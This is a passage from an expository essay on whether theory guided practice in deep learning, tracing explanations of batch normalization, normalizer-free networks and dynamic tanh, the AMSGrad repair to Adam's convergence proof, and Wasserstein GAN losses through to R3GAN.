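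People could certainly have found some of gradient boosting without the explanation. Fitting the residuals of an earlier fit is an old idea, and Bühlmann and Yu trace a two-step version, called "twicing", to John Tukey in 1977. Friedman treated the squared-error case only as a check that the general recipe gave something sensible. But the absolute-error algorithm fits a tree to just plus and minus ones and then sets the leaf values to medians, and it is hard to see why anyone would try that without first working out the gradient.

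## Batch normalization: a refuted explanation and the methods that replaced it

Batch normalization, which Rahimi used as an example of alchemy, was introduced with an explanation of why it worked. Three years later, an experiment showed that this explanation was almost certainly wrong. Researchers have since proposed several others, one of which led to networks that don't use batch normalization.

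### What the method does

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds them up, and applies a simple nonlinear function. The usual choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Batch normalization, introduced by Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, rescales the numbers inside a layer, usually just before the nonlinear function. Suppose one unit of the network computes the values $x_1,\dots,x_m$ on the $m$ examples in a training batch. Then

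$$\mu = \frac1m\sum_i x_i, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac1m\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2, \qquad y_i = \gamma\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta .$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Training adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$ along with the weights, so the network can undo the rescaling where that helps.

A batch of four examples with values 2, 4, 6 and 8 has a mean of 5 and a variance of 5, so with $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$ the outputs are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the 8 is replaced with a 20, the mean rises to 8 and the variance to 50, and the first output becomes −0.85, although the first example has not changed. During training, the output for one example therefore depends on the other examples in the batch. After training, the network uses fixed averages instead.

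Ioffe and Szegedy tried the method on Inception, an image classifier, using ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1000 categories. Plain Inception needed 31 million training steps to reach 72.2 per cent accuracy. With batch normalization and no other change, it needed 13.3 million. They then raised the learning rate fivefold and made several other changes, such as weakening the usual protections against overfitting, and it needed only 2.1 million. The often-quoted 14-fold reduction in steps therefore comes from batch normalization and these other changes together. But plain Inception could not have used the higher learning rate, because at that rate its weights grew until they overflowed.

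### Internal covariate shift and the noise test

Each layer takes its inputs from the layers before it, so the distribution of those inputs keeps changing as the earlier layers train. Ioffe and Szegedy called this internal covariate shift. They argued that it slows training because every layer must keep readjusting, and that batch normalization helps by holding the mean and variance of the inputs steady.

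Their direct evidence was a plot from a small network trained on handwritten digits, in which the inputs to one typical unit drifted much less with batch normalization than without it. The plot doesn't show that these steadier inputs made training faster. Lipton and Steinhardt made the same objection in 2018, as *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) recounts.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested the link by reintroducing the shift. They trained three versions of VGG, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten categories. One had no normalization, one had batch normalization, and the third had batch normalization followed by random noise. The noise had a non-zero mean and a variance other than one, and both changed at every step, so the distribution of inputs to later layers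 kept changing.

The noisy network trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalization, and much better than the unnormalized network. Yet its inputs were visibly less stable than the unnormalized network's. When Santurkar and colleagues added the same noise to the unnormalized network, it did not train at all.

"How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?" also measured the shift through gradients, since a defender of the original account could object that mean and variance are the wrong measure. For each layer, it compared the gradient before and after updating all the earlier layers. The two should be similar if the shift is small. Networks with batch normalization often showed no less shift than networks without it, and sometimes showed more. In a 25-layer network without nonlinear functions, the two gradients were almost the same without batch normalization. Adding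 batch normalization made them almost uncorrelated, even though the network then trained far better.

Together, these results make the 2015 explanation very hard to defend. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) says that it seems invalid, but that it is no worse than thousands of similarly vague claims made every year.

### The smoother loss surface

Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalization makes the loss surface smoother. On a smooth surface the gradient changes slowly as the weights move, so it remains a good guide over a longer step, which allows a higher learning rate. They measured how much the loss and its gradient varied along the direction of each step, and found much less variation with batch normalization.

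They also proved a bound for a single normalization layer. Let $y_j$ be the values that unit $j$ computes on a batch, $\hat y_j$ the same values after normalization, $L$ the loss without the layer and $\hat L$ the loss with it. Then

$$\|\nabla_{y_j}\hat L\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{\gamma^2}{\sigma_j^2}\left(\|\nabla_{y_j} L\|^2 - \frac1m\langle \mathbf 1,\nabla_{y_j}L\rangle^2 - \frac1m\langle \nabla_{y_j}L,\hat y_j\rangle^2\right).$$

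The subtracted terms are never negative, so the gradient is smaller with the layer than without it unless $\gamma$ is large compared with $\sigma_j$. The theorem compares two networks at a moment when they have the same weights, so it does not apply once their weights diverge during training.

That gap matters because *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that the difference in smoothness disappears along the training path. If the loss has curvature $\kappa$ in some direction and the learning rate is $\eta$, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum in that direction by $1-\eta\kappa$. Above $\kappa = 2/\eta$ this factor is less than −1, and the weights overshoot the minimum by more at each step. In the experiments, which computed each gradient from the whole training set, the curvature rose to about $2/\eta$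 and stayed there, with or without batch normalization.

One of Santurkar and colleagues' plots fits this pattern. At a learning rate of 0.1, their measure of smoothness hovered around 20 for both networks, which is 2 divided by 0.1. The normalized network looked smoother in another plot, but that plot measured smoothness over a distance 30 times longer than a training step. Over the length of a real step, the two networks were equally smooth. Batch normalization still made training faster at every learning rate in the 2021 comparison, so something else must account for at least part of its benefit. The longer-distance result may still explain why normalized networks tolerate larger steps.

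De and Smith (2020), in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, questioned whether batch normalization helps mainly by allowing larger steps. They searched for the best learning rate at many batch sizes. With small batches, the best rate was about the same with and without normalization and far below the highest rate at which training stayed stable, but the normalized network was more accurate. The higher limit on the learning rate helped only with large batches.

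These experiments used residual networks, which Santurkar and colleagues had left out because such networks seemed to have several of batch normalization's benefits built in. The two groups were therefore partly explaining different things.

### How signals grow in a residual network

A residual network consists of blocks that add something to their input instead of replacing it. If $x_\ell$ is the input to block $\ell$, the output is

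$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + f_\ell(x_\ell),$$

where $f_\ell$ is a short stack of layers, the residual branch. The unchanged copy of $x_\ell$ travels along the skip connection. With the usual initial weights, networks of this kind become very hard to train at a depth of hundreds of layers unless they have batch normalization.

De and Smith worked out why by following the variance of the signal before training starts. With standard random weights, an unnormalized branch produces an output with the same variance as its input. Each block adds the two together, and because they are uncorrelated, the variance doubles. After 100 blocks it has grown by a factor of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$.

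Batch normalization on the residual branch first rescales the signal to variance 1, so each block adds only about 1 to the variance. The variance entering block $\ell$ is then roughly $\ell$, and the branch supplies about $1/(\ell+1)$ of the output variance, which is half at the first block and 1 per cent at the 99th. Most blocks in a deep network therefore start training close to the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, and gradients pass back through them almost intact.

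If this is the reason, a network should train without batch normalization as long as something else makes the branches small at the start. De and Smith multiplied each branch by a single adjustable number that starts at zero, a one-line change they called SkipInit. They also tried dividing each block's output by $\sqrt2$. This stops the explosion but leaves the branch and the skip connection equally strong, so it tests whether preventing explosion is enough. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10, where $d$ is the number of blocks.

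| Method | 16 layers | 100 layers | 1000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | 93.5% | 94.7% | 94.6% |
| Block output divided by √2 | 92.4% | 88.9% | failed |
| Multiplier starting at 1 | 93.0% | failed | failed |
| Multiplier starting at 1/√d | 93.0% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| Multiplier starting at 0 (SkipInit) | 93.3% | 94.2% | 94.3% |

This is much better evidence than a plot of steadier inputs, because De and Smith changed the supposed cause directly and found that the deepest networks trained only when the branches started small. But SkipInit did not recover every benefit of batch normalization. On ImageNet, with batches of 256 images, it reached 74.9 per cent accuracy against batch normalization's 75.0. With batches of 4096, it fell to 70.8 per cent while batch normalization stayed at 74.9.

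### Fixup came first

Zhang, Dauphin and Ma (2019) trained deep residual networks without normalization in *Fixup Initialization*, a year before De and Smith's explanation, so that explanation did not lead to the first successful replacement. They started from an analysis of exploding gradients and asked how large the initial weights should be for one training step to change the network's output by an amount proportional to $\eta$, regardless of depth.

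Suppose there are $L$ branches with $m$ layers each. The changes from different branches push the output in similar directions, so they add up, and each branch should contribute about $\eta/L$. Now simplify a branch to a product of $m$ numbers, $F(x) = a_1a_2\cdots a_m x$. The slope of $F$ with respect to one of these numbers is the product of the others times $x$. A gradient step changes that number by $\eta$ times the slope, which changes $F$ by $\eta$ times the slope squared. The slope must therefore be about $1/\sqrt L$. If $x$ is about 1 and the factors are equal, $a^{m-1} = L^{-1/2}$, so

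$$a = L^{-1/(2m-2)} .$$

In a network with 100 branches of two layers each, Fixup multiplies the usual initial weights by 0.1. It also starts the last layer of every branch at zero and adds a few adjustable scalars.

After one pass through the data, a 10,000-layer network with Fixup did as well as one with batch normalization. On ImageNet, a 50-layer network had a test error of 27.6 per cent with Fixup and 23.6 per cent with batch normalization. The Fixup network had the lower training error, so it was overfitting. Adding Mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of images, cut Fixup's test error to 24.0 per cent, still slightly worse than the 23.3 per cent for batch normalization with Mixup. In machine translation, Fixup matched or slightly beat the normalization method then in use.

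Zhang and colleagues considered the scaling formula essential. De and Smith later found that it was unnecessary at typical batch sizes, because setting the last layer of each branch to zero also keeps the branches small. Several groups had already noticed that starting branches at or near zero helped. So people could have found this part of the method without the theory, and to some extent they already had.

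### Normalizer-free networks

The clearest path from explanation to method runs through Brock, De and Smith (2021), in *Characterizing signal propagation to close the performance gap in unnormalized ResNets*. Batch normalization measures the size of the signal and divides by it. They calculated the size in advance instead. Each block divides its input by this figure before the branch, and then scales what the branch adds by a constant $\alpha$:

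$$z_\ell = \frac{x_\ell}{\beta_\ell}, \qquad x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + \alpha\, f_\ell(z_\ell).$$

Here $\beta_\ell$ is the standard deviation they expect at that depth, and $f_\ell$ preserves variance at the start of training. Each block then adds $\alpha^2$ to the variance. With their choice of $\alpha = 0.2$, the variance grows from 1 to 1.04 to 1.08 and so on.

When they plotted the signal at every depth of an untrained network, they found a problem this calculation had missed. The ReLU never produces negative numbers, so its average output is positive. Unless the weights going into a unit happen to sum to zero, the unit receives an offset that is the same for every example, and such offsets build up with depth until they drown out the differences between examples. Their remedy adapts an existing technique, weight standardization. For a unit with $N$ inputs, they replace its weights by

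$$\hat W_{ij} = c\,\frac{W_{ij}-\mu_i}{\sigma_i\sqrt N},$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the unit's own weights. The constant $c$ keeps the variance at 1, and for the ReLU it is about 1.71. The weights now sum to zero, so the offset disappears. This is still a kind of normalization, but it acts on weights and not on signals, so examples in a batch no longer affect one another.

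With extra protection against overfitting, a 288-layer network of this type reached 79.5 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, the same as with batch normalization. With batches of only four images, which make batch statistics very noisy, a 50-layer version reached 69.9 per cent, against 55.7 for its normalized counterpart. But when Brock and colleagues applied the recipe to the smallest EfficientNet, a member of the leading family of image classifiers at the time, the resulting network was 3.2 points less accurate than the original. They also found that ways of altering training images that had been developed on normalized networks made their own networks worse. Batch normalization benefited from being the established method, an advantage that Rahimi and Recht had described for optimizers.

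Training also became unstable with large batches. A month later Brock, De and colleagues (2021), in *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization*, added adaptive gradient clipping. If $W_i$ is the list of weights going into unit $i$ and $G_i$ is their gradient, then

$$G_i \;\to\; \lambda\,\frac{\|W_i\|}{\|G_i\|}\,G_i \qquad\text{whenever}\qquad \frac{\|G_i\|}{\|W_i\|} > \lambda .$$

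With $\lambda = 0.01$, a unit whose weights have length 2 has its gradient limited to length 0.02, so a gradient of length 0.1 shrinks to a fifth of its size. The idea that a step is risky when it is large relative to the weights is a sensible heuristic, but it does not follow from the analysis of signals at initialization. They clipped unit by unit instead of layer by layer simply because it worked better.

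The resulting NFNets set records in early 2021. One matched the 84.7 per cent accuracy of EfficientNet-B7 on ImageNet and trained 8.7 times faster. The largest reached 86.5 per cent, compared with 85.8 for the best earlier model trained without extra data, though the NFNet also used a recent optimization technique, sharpness-aware minimization.

Most of the 8.7-fold speed gain came from redesigning the network to suit the hardware, so it is weak evidence about normalization. When Brock and colleagues trained the redesigned network with batch normalization, it was only 20 to 40 per cent slower and slightly less accurate. The two largest models they tried with batch normalization were unstable, but the researchers suspected that low-precision arithmetic was the cause.

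### Transformers and dynamic tanh

By then the field was moving to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. These mostly use layer normalization, which computes the mean and variance across the numbers that represent a single token (a word or piece of a word), so no example depends on the rest of the batch. LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek use RMSNorm, a simpler version that doesn't subtract the mean. So other normalizers, rather than the normalizer-free methods, replaced batch normalization in the most prominent models.

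Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, found a much simpler way to drop these layers. LeCun is one of the co-authors, and the method has the kind of origin he defended in 2017. They took three trained transformers, for images, speech and image generation, and plotted what went into each normalization layer against what came out. In the deeper layers the points formed an S-shaped curve, like the function tanh. About 99 per cent of points lay on the nearly straight middle part, and the layer squashed the few extreme values. So they replaced each layer with

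$$\text{DyT}(x) = \gamma\tanh(\alpha x)+\beta,$$

where training adjusts $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. They called this dynamic tanh. It needs no averages at all.

LLaMA models of four sizes, from 7 to 70 billion weights, were trained with dynamic tanh instead of RMSNorm. The final training loss was the same as with RMSNorm for the two larger models and 0.01 higher for the two smaller ones. Training the 7-billion model was about 8 per cent faster. Image transformers failed to train with only the scaling and no tanh, which supports the idea that squashing extreme values matters. But the language models needed careful tuning of the starting value of $\alpha$, and dynamic tanh did poorly as a replacement for batch normalization in older residual networks.

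In the same experiments, the methods that came from theory did worse than layer normalization. On ImageNet, a transformer with layer normalization reached 82.3 per cent accuracy, against 77.2 with Fixup and 74.1 with SkipInit, even after a search over learning rates. Dynamic tanh reached 82.8 per cent with the same search and 82.5 without it.

Theoretical work soon followed. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives a related function, DyISRU, that handles outliers more like layer normalization does. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) reports that another S-shaped curve, based on the error function from statistics, gives better results than layer normalization or dynamic tanh. Experiments first identified properties the curve needs, such as being bounded and centred on zero, and a search among curves with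 those properties then found it.

Despite this work, *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, February 2026) still described normalization layers as standard in transformers. Its method phased out the internal layers during training with a small increase in loss. The final layer had the separate function of fixing the scale of the numbers from which the model computes its predictions, and removing it required an extra term in the loss.

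### Which explanation was productive

The study of signal size gave the productive explanation. It showed that batch normalization shrinks the residual branches, which a designer can also do with a multiplier or a formula for the initial weights. The smoothness account, like the margin theory of boosting, names a quantity that should improve but gives little guidance on how to improve it by other means. Santurkar and colleagues tried several other ways of normalizing, and these mostly worked about as well as batch normalization, but no better.

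The refuted explanation still had some use. It motivated batch normalization itself and *Normalization Propagation* (2016), an attempt to remove covariate shift without batch statistics. That work supplied part of the method that Brock, De and Smith developed from a better theory. They cite it for an earlier version of their variance calculation and for the constant they use with the ReLU.

The normalizer-free networks are a new method derived from an explanation, and for a time they beat a strong baseline, but they did not displace normalization. The analysis that produced them covers the start of training in residual networks. Batch normalization has other benefits, such as stability with large batches and some protection against overfitting, and Brock and colleagues had to replace these one at a time. Dynamic tanh, which came from looking at a plot, has so far carried over to transformers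 better than Fixup or SkipInit.

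## Two repairs prompted by theory: AMSGrad and the Wasserstein GAN

Fixup and the normalizer-free networks replaced a component that worked. In the next two cases, theorists argued that a popular method was faulty and used the fault to derive a repair. With the Adam optimizer, the fault was in the proof that it converges, and most people still use Adam without the repair. With generative adversarial networks, anyone who tried to train one could see the fault. Part of the repair for these networks is still in use, although the theory behind it has not held up well.

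### The error in Adam's proof

Kingma and Ba's convergence theorem is about online optimization. At step $t$ the algorithm picks a point $x_t$, then learns the loss function $f_t$ and pays $f_t(x_t)$. In network training, $f_t$ would be the loss on the $t$-th batch. The regret after $T$ steps is the difference between what the algorithm paid and what the best single point would have paid:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x_t) - \min_x \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x).$$

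According to the theorem, $R_T/T$ falls to zero for convex losses, so in the long run Adam does as well on average as the best fixed point.

Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, which they first presented in 2018, found the mistake. Adam's effective learning rate is $\alpha_t/\sqrt{v_t}$, where $v_t$ is the running average of squared gradients. The proof assumes that this rate never rises, or equivalently that

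$$\Gamma_t = \frac{\sqrt{v_t}}{\alpha_t} - \frac{\sqrt{v_{t-1}}}{\alpha_{t-1}} \;\ge\; 0 .$$

The regret bound contains the sum of $\Gamma_t\,(x_t-x^*)^2$ over all steps, where $x^*$ is the best fixed point. If no $\Gamma_t$ is negative, replacing every squared distance with its largest possible value $D^2$ makes the sum telescope to $D^2\sqrt{v_T}/\alpha_T$. With $\alpha_t=\alpha/\sqrt t$, this grows only as $\sqrt T$, so the average regret goes to zero. The condition holds for gradient descent and for AdaGrad, which gives old gradients as much weight as new ones. It fails for Adam because $v_t$ shrinks as the weight on a large past gradient decays.

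Reddi and colleagues then showed that the theorem itself was false. In their counterexample, $x$ lies between −1 and 1, and the loss is $Cx$ at every third step and $-x$ at the other two, with $C$ above 2. Over three steps the losses add up to $(C-2)x$, so the best point is −1. They set $\beta_1$ to 0 and $\beta_2$ to $1/(1+C^2)$. For $C=3$, $\beta_2$ is 0.1, and once $v_t$ has settled into its cycle, the moves are as follows, in multiples of the learning rate.

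| Gradient | Gradient descent | $\sqrt{v_t}$ in Adam | Adam | AMSGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −3 | 2.86 | −1.05 | −1.05 |
| −1 | +1 | 1.31 | +0.76 | +0.35 |
| −1 | +1 | 1.04 | +0.97 | +0.35 |
| Whole cycle | −1 | | +0.68 | −0.35 |

Adam divides the large gradient by a large number and the small gradients by small ones, so all three moves are about the same size. Two of the three go the wrong way, so Adam drifts to +1, the worst point available.

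The last column is the repair. AMSGrad keeps the largest $v_t$ so far and divides by its square root:

$$\hat v_t = \max(\hat v_{t-1},\, v_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t - \alpha_t\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}},$$

where $m_t$ is Adam's running average of the gradient. Since $\hat v_t$ can never fall, no $\Gamma_t$ is negative, and that step of the proof works again.

Few people would set $\beta_2$ to 0.1, but Reddi and colleagues also proved that for any fixed settings with $\beta_1<\sqrt{\beta_2}$, Adam fails on some sequence of this kind. They ran a simulation with the more usual values $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.99$, using a slope of 1010 once every 101 steps and −10 otherwise. Adam again went to +1 and AMSGrad to −1.

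AMSGrad's convergence proof also had an error. Tran and Le (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, pointed out that it treats unequal values of a hyperparameter as equal, as Adam's proof had done. They gave a corrected proof that AMSGrad does converge. *Convergence Analyses of Online ADAM Algorithm in Convex Setting* (2019) also reports a flaw in the regret bound and gives another proof.

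### AMSGrad in practice

Reddi and colleagues compared AMSGrad with Adam in what they called a preliminary study, tuning both by grid search. AMSGrad had lower training and test loss on handwritten digits, using a model with no hidden layers, and on CIFAR-10, using a small image network.

A larger, independent comparison did not confirm this advantage. Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2020), in *Descending through a Crowded Valley*, tested 15 optimizers on eight tasks in more than 50,000 training runs. With the largest tuning budget and a constant learning rate, Adam had the better average test result on five tasks and AMSGrad on three. Most gaps were small. The widest in accuracy was on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 categories, where Adam reached 54.8 per cent and AMSGrad 52.3. When the learning rate rose at the start and fell at the end, each optimizer did better on four tasks. AMSGrad's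 default settings also did badly on several tasks, whereas Adam's were usually hard to beat. The benchmark did not include transformers, so it is weak evidence about language models.

AMSGrad's guarantee also has a drawback. Suppose a weight's gradients are usually about 1 in size, and one unusual batch produces a gradient of 100. With $\beta_2$ at 0.999, $v_t$ jumps from 1 to about 11, and the steps become 3.3 times smaller. In Adam the effect is mostly gone after about 5,000 steps, but in AMSGrad it is permanent unless someone raises the learning rate. This protects against the counterexample, in which the rare large gradient is the informative one, but it is a disadvantage if the large gradient was just noise.

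Users have mostly stayed with Adam. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes AMSGrad as important in theory but says AdamW is more common for large language models. AdamW adds a separate step to Adam that shrinks the weights slightly, which addresses a different problem from the one AMSGrad was designed to fix. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) lists the settings of several well-known models. GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 all used $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.95$, which satisfy the condition in Reddi and colleagues' theorem. By that theorem, Adam fails on some problem with these settings, yet all three models trained well.

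### Choosing the settings after the problem

*Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2022) offered an explanation, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) extended in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*. Reddi and colleagues fix $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ first and then construct a problem on which Adam fails with those settings, whereas practitioners start with a problem and adjust the settings until training works.

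Zhang and colleagues proved that in this order Adam converges. Suppose the data are split into $n$ batches. If $\beta_1<\sqrt{\beta_2}$ and

$$\beta_2 \;\ge\; 1 - O\!\left(\frac{1-\beta_1^n}{n^5}\right),$$

then Adam approaches points where the gradient is zero, or a neighbourhood of such points if the batches still disagree there. The proof doesn't need the loss to be convex. A large $\beta_2$ makes $v_t$ change slowly, so Adam divides large and small gradients by nearly the same number. When $\beta_2$ is too small, they give examples on which Adam diverges to infinity.

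They also trained networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 with 2,500 combinations of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$. With a large $\beta_2$, the error was low for almost any $\beta_1$. When both were small, the error was about 1.4 times higher.

The threshold itself can't be used in practice to choose $\beta_2$, because doubling the number of batches divides the permitted gap between $\beta_2$ and 1 by about 32, so $\beta_2$ soon has to be absurdly close to 1. Zhang and colleagues also do not claim that the formula is tight. But it implies that $\beta_2$ should be larger when batches are smaller, because there are then more of them. Experiments on language models support this. In one that Zhang and colleagues cite, the best $\beta_2$ for a model with 1.2 billion weights was 0.999 at a batch size of 64 and 0.95 at 2048 and above. The implication is useful for setting $\beta_2$, although Reddi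 and colleagues had already noted that a large $\beta_2$ helps in practice and that their example suggests why.

In July 2026, Heilman and Mohanty proved that for every fixed $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ below 1, Adam fails on the three-step example if $C$ is close enough to 2, and that the same holds for AdamW and Muon. Zhang and colleagues' result still holds, because they showed only that each problem in their class has some settings that work, and those settings can differ between problems.

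Adam's failure in this example is nearly harmless at the default settings of 0.9 and 0.999. Heilman and Mohanty's formulas imply that, at these settings, Adam moves toward the wrong endpoint only if $C$ lies between 2 and about 2.00005. The two endpoints are then almost equally good, so choosing the wrong one raises the loss by at most about 0.00004 per step. The failure can be worse in examples with longer cycles.

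### The two-network game

Generative adversarial networks, or GANs, had more obvious trouble. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced them in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) as a way to produce realistic images. One network, the generator $G$, turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image. Another, the discriminator $D$, looks at an image and estimates the probability that it is real. The discriminator trains to maximize

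$$\mathbb E_{x}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb E_{z}\big[\log(1-D(G(z)))\big],$$

where $x$ is a real image, and the generator trains to make the second term small by fooling the discriminator.

The original paper already contained a fix for a problem with this game. A new generator makes poor images, which the discriminator confidently rejects. If $D$ is the sigmoid of a score $s$, as it usually is, the slope of $\log(1-D)$ with respect to $s$ is $-D$. When $D$ is 0.001, the generator therefore gets almost no training signal, even though its images most need improvement at this stage. Goodfellow and colleagues instead trained the generator to maximize $\log D(G(z))$, whose slope is $1-D$, or 0.999. This version, called the non-saturating GAN, worked better, but training was still unstable, and people searched by trial and error for architectures that trained reliably.

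### Arjovsky and Bottou's diagnosis

If the discriminator is as good as possible, the quantity above equals $2\,\mathrm{JSD}-2\log 2$, where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart the distributions of real and generated images are. In practice, the generator's updates got worse as the discriminator improved, even though the formula seems to imply that one should train the discriminator fully before each generator step, so that the generator lowers an accurate measure.

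Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, explained why. A generator that starts from 100 random numbers produces images on a surface with at most 100 dimensions, inside a space with one dimension for every pixel value. Real images also seem to lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than that space. Two such surfaces almost never share more than a negligible part, just as two curves drawn at random in a room rarely touch. Some discriminator can then separate real from generated images perfectly, and its gradient is zero on both surfaces. The divergence stays at its maximum of $\log 2$ however close the surfaces are.

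They also bounded the generator's gradient when the discriminator is within $\epsilon$ of the perfect one, in both its values and its slopes:

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb E_z[\log(1-D(G(z)))]\big\| \;<\; M\,\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the generator's weights, and $M$ limits how fast the generator's images change as the weights change. As the discriminator approaches perfection, the gradient vanishes. They argued that the non-saturating loss avoids this but makes the updates highly unstable.

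To test the diagnosis, they trained a GAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze the generator, and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The new discriminator's error fell quickly towards zero every time, even against the generator trained for 25 passes, whose images looked very good. Its accuracy sometimes reached 100 per cent in fewer than 50 steps. The experiment supports the diagnosis well because it checks the supposed cause directly.

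### The Wasserstein loss

*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) uses the Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, because it gives a direction to move in when the divergence does not. If each distribution is a heap of soil, the distance is the least work needed to turn one heap into the other, where work is the amount of soil moved times how far it travels.

They illustrated the difference with two parallel lines. The real data are spread evenly along a vertical line at 0, and the generator's output along a similar line at $\theta$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is $\log 2$ for every $\theta$ except 0, so its gradient is zero whenever the lines are apart, and gradient descent cannot move $\theta$ toward 0. The Wasserstein distance is $|\theta|$, which falls steadily as the lines approach each other.

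Nobody can search through every way of moving the soil, but a theorem of Kantorovich and Rubinstein gives another formula:

$$W = \max_{f}\; \mathbb E_{x}[f(x)] - \mathbb E_{z}[f(G(z))],$$

where $f$ ranges over functions whose output never changes by more than the distance between their inputs. Mathematicians call these 1-Lipschitz. In the example with lines, for positive $\theta$, the function that returns minus the horizontal position gives 0 for real data and $-\theta$ for generated data, a difference of $\theta$. The discriminator can therefore become a critic, a network that gives each image a score instead of a probability and trains to make this difference large. The generator trains to make it small.

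The derivation requires that the critic not be too steep, but it does not provide a practical way to enforce this. Arjovsky and colleagues clipped every weight of the critic to between −0.01 and 0.01 after each update, which they called a "clearly terrible" way to enforce the constraint. A loose limit makes the critic slow to train, and a tight one can make gradients vanish again. Even so, when they trained on photographs of bedrooms, the critic's loss tracked image quality, unlike an ordinary GAN's loss, and training was more stable.

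Ishaan Gulrajani and colleagues replaced the clipping within months, in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017). A smooth function is 1-Lipschitz exactly when its gradient has length at most 1 everywhere, so they added a penalty to the critic's loss:

$$\lambda\, \mathbb E_{\hat x}\Big[\big(\|\nabla_{\hat x} f(\hat x)\| - 1\big)^2\Big],$$

where each $\hat x$ is a random point on a straight line between a real and a generated image. Training became more stable again. As *Improving the Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2018) points out, however, the penalty acts only at the sampled points, so the critic can break the rule elsewhere.

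### A tuned comparison, and a distance that nobody measured

In late 2017, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues at Google Brain compared leading GANs, including Wasserstein versions, using a large search over hyperparameters (*Are GANs Created Equal?*, 2017). Given enough tuning and restarts, most of them reached similar scores, and none consistently beat the non-saturating GAN of 2014. Lucic and colleagues suggested that some reported improvements came from bigger computing budgets and more tuning, so undertuned baselines may again have made new methods look better than they were.

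This is strong evidence against the idea that the Wasserstein loss makes better images, but weaker evidence about stability. A method that needs fewer restarts is still useful even if another method's best run is just as good.

The theory did worse when researchers checked whether the critic measures the Wasserstein distance. *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)* (2021) reports that several Wasserstein GANs do not approximate this distance between the two distributions. One reason is that estimating it takes impractically many images. A critic can at best estimate the distance between two small batches, and versions that did so more accurately produced worse images. Even the exact distance is flawed because it compares images pixel by pixel. Moving a striped pattern slightly to one side can change nearly every pixel without changing what a person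 sees.

*Training Wasserstein GANs without gradient penalties* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes an exception, a method that estimated the Wasserstein distance accurately and still produced competitive images on three small datasets. But the usual Wasserstein GANs worked without accurate estimates, so their success cannot come from minimizing that distance.

### What survived

The gradient penalty outlasted the theory it came from. By the 2020s most image generation had moved to diffusion models, which build a picture by removing noise in many steps, but some researchers thought GANs were needlessly complicated. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) introduced R3GAN, a simplified GAN that drops many of the tricks earlier ones had needed and uses a modern architecture. It was competitive with the best models of its size.

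*Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) describes R3GAN's loss, in which the discriminator judges real and generated images in pairs, by how much more real one looks than the other. Two penalties push the discriminator's gradient towards 0, one at real images and the other at generated ones. The loss does not come from the Wasserstein distance.

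A toy example shows why the target is now 0 and not 1. Suppose all the real data sit at 0, the generator's output is a single number $\theta$, and the critic is $f(x)=\psi x$. The generator tries to raise $\psi\theta$ and the critic tries to lower it. With very small steps,

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \psi, \qquad \frac{d\psi}{dt} = -\theta .$$

Then $\theta^2+\psi^2$ never changes, so the two networks circle the solution at $\theta=\psi=0$ forever. A penalty of $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$ on the critic's slope adds $-\gamma\psi$ to the second equation, so $\theta^2+\psi^2$ shrinks at the rate $2\gamma\psi^2$ and the networks spiral in to the solution. A penalty that pulled the slope towards 1 instead would keep pushing the generator away even after it had matched the data.

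R3GAN comes with a proof of this kind of local convergence, so training that starts close enough to the solution will reach it. The theory was useful in practice because a stable loss let R3GAN's designers remove the old tricks and see which ones they still needed.

### A fault in a proof and a fault in practice

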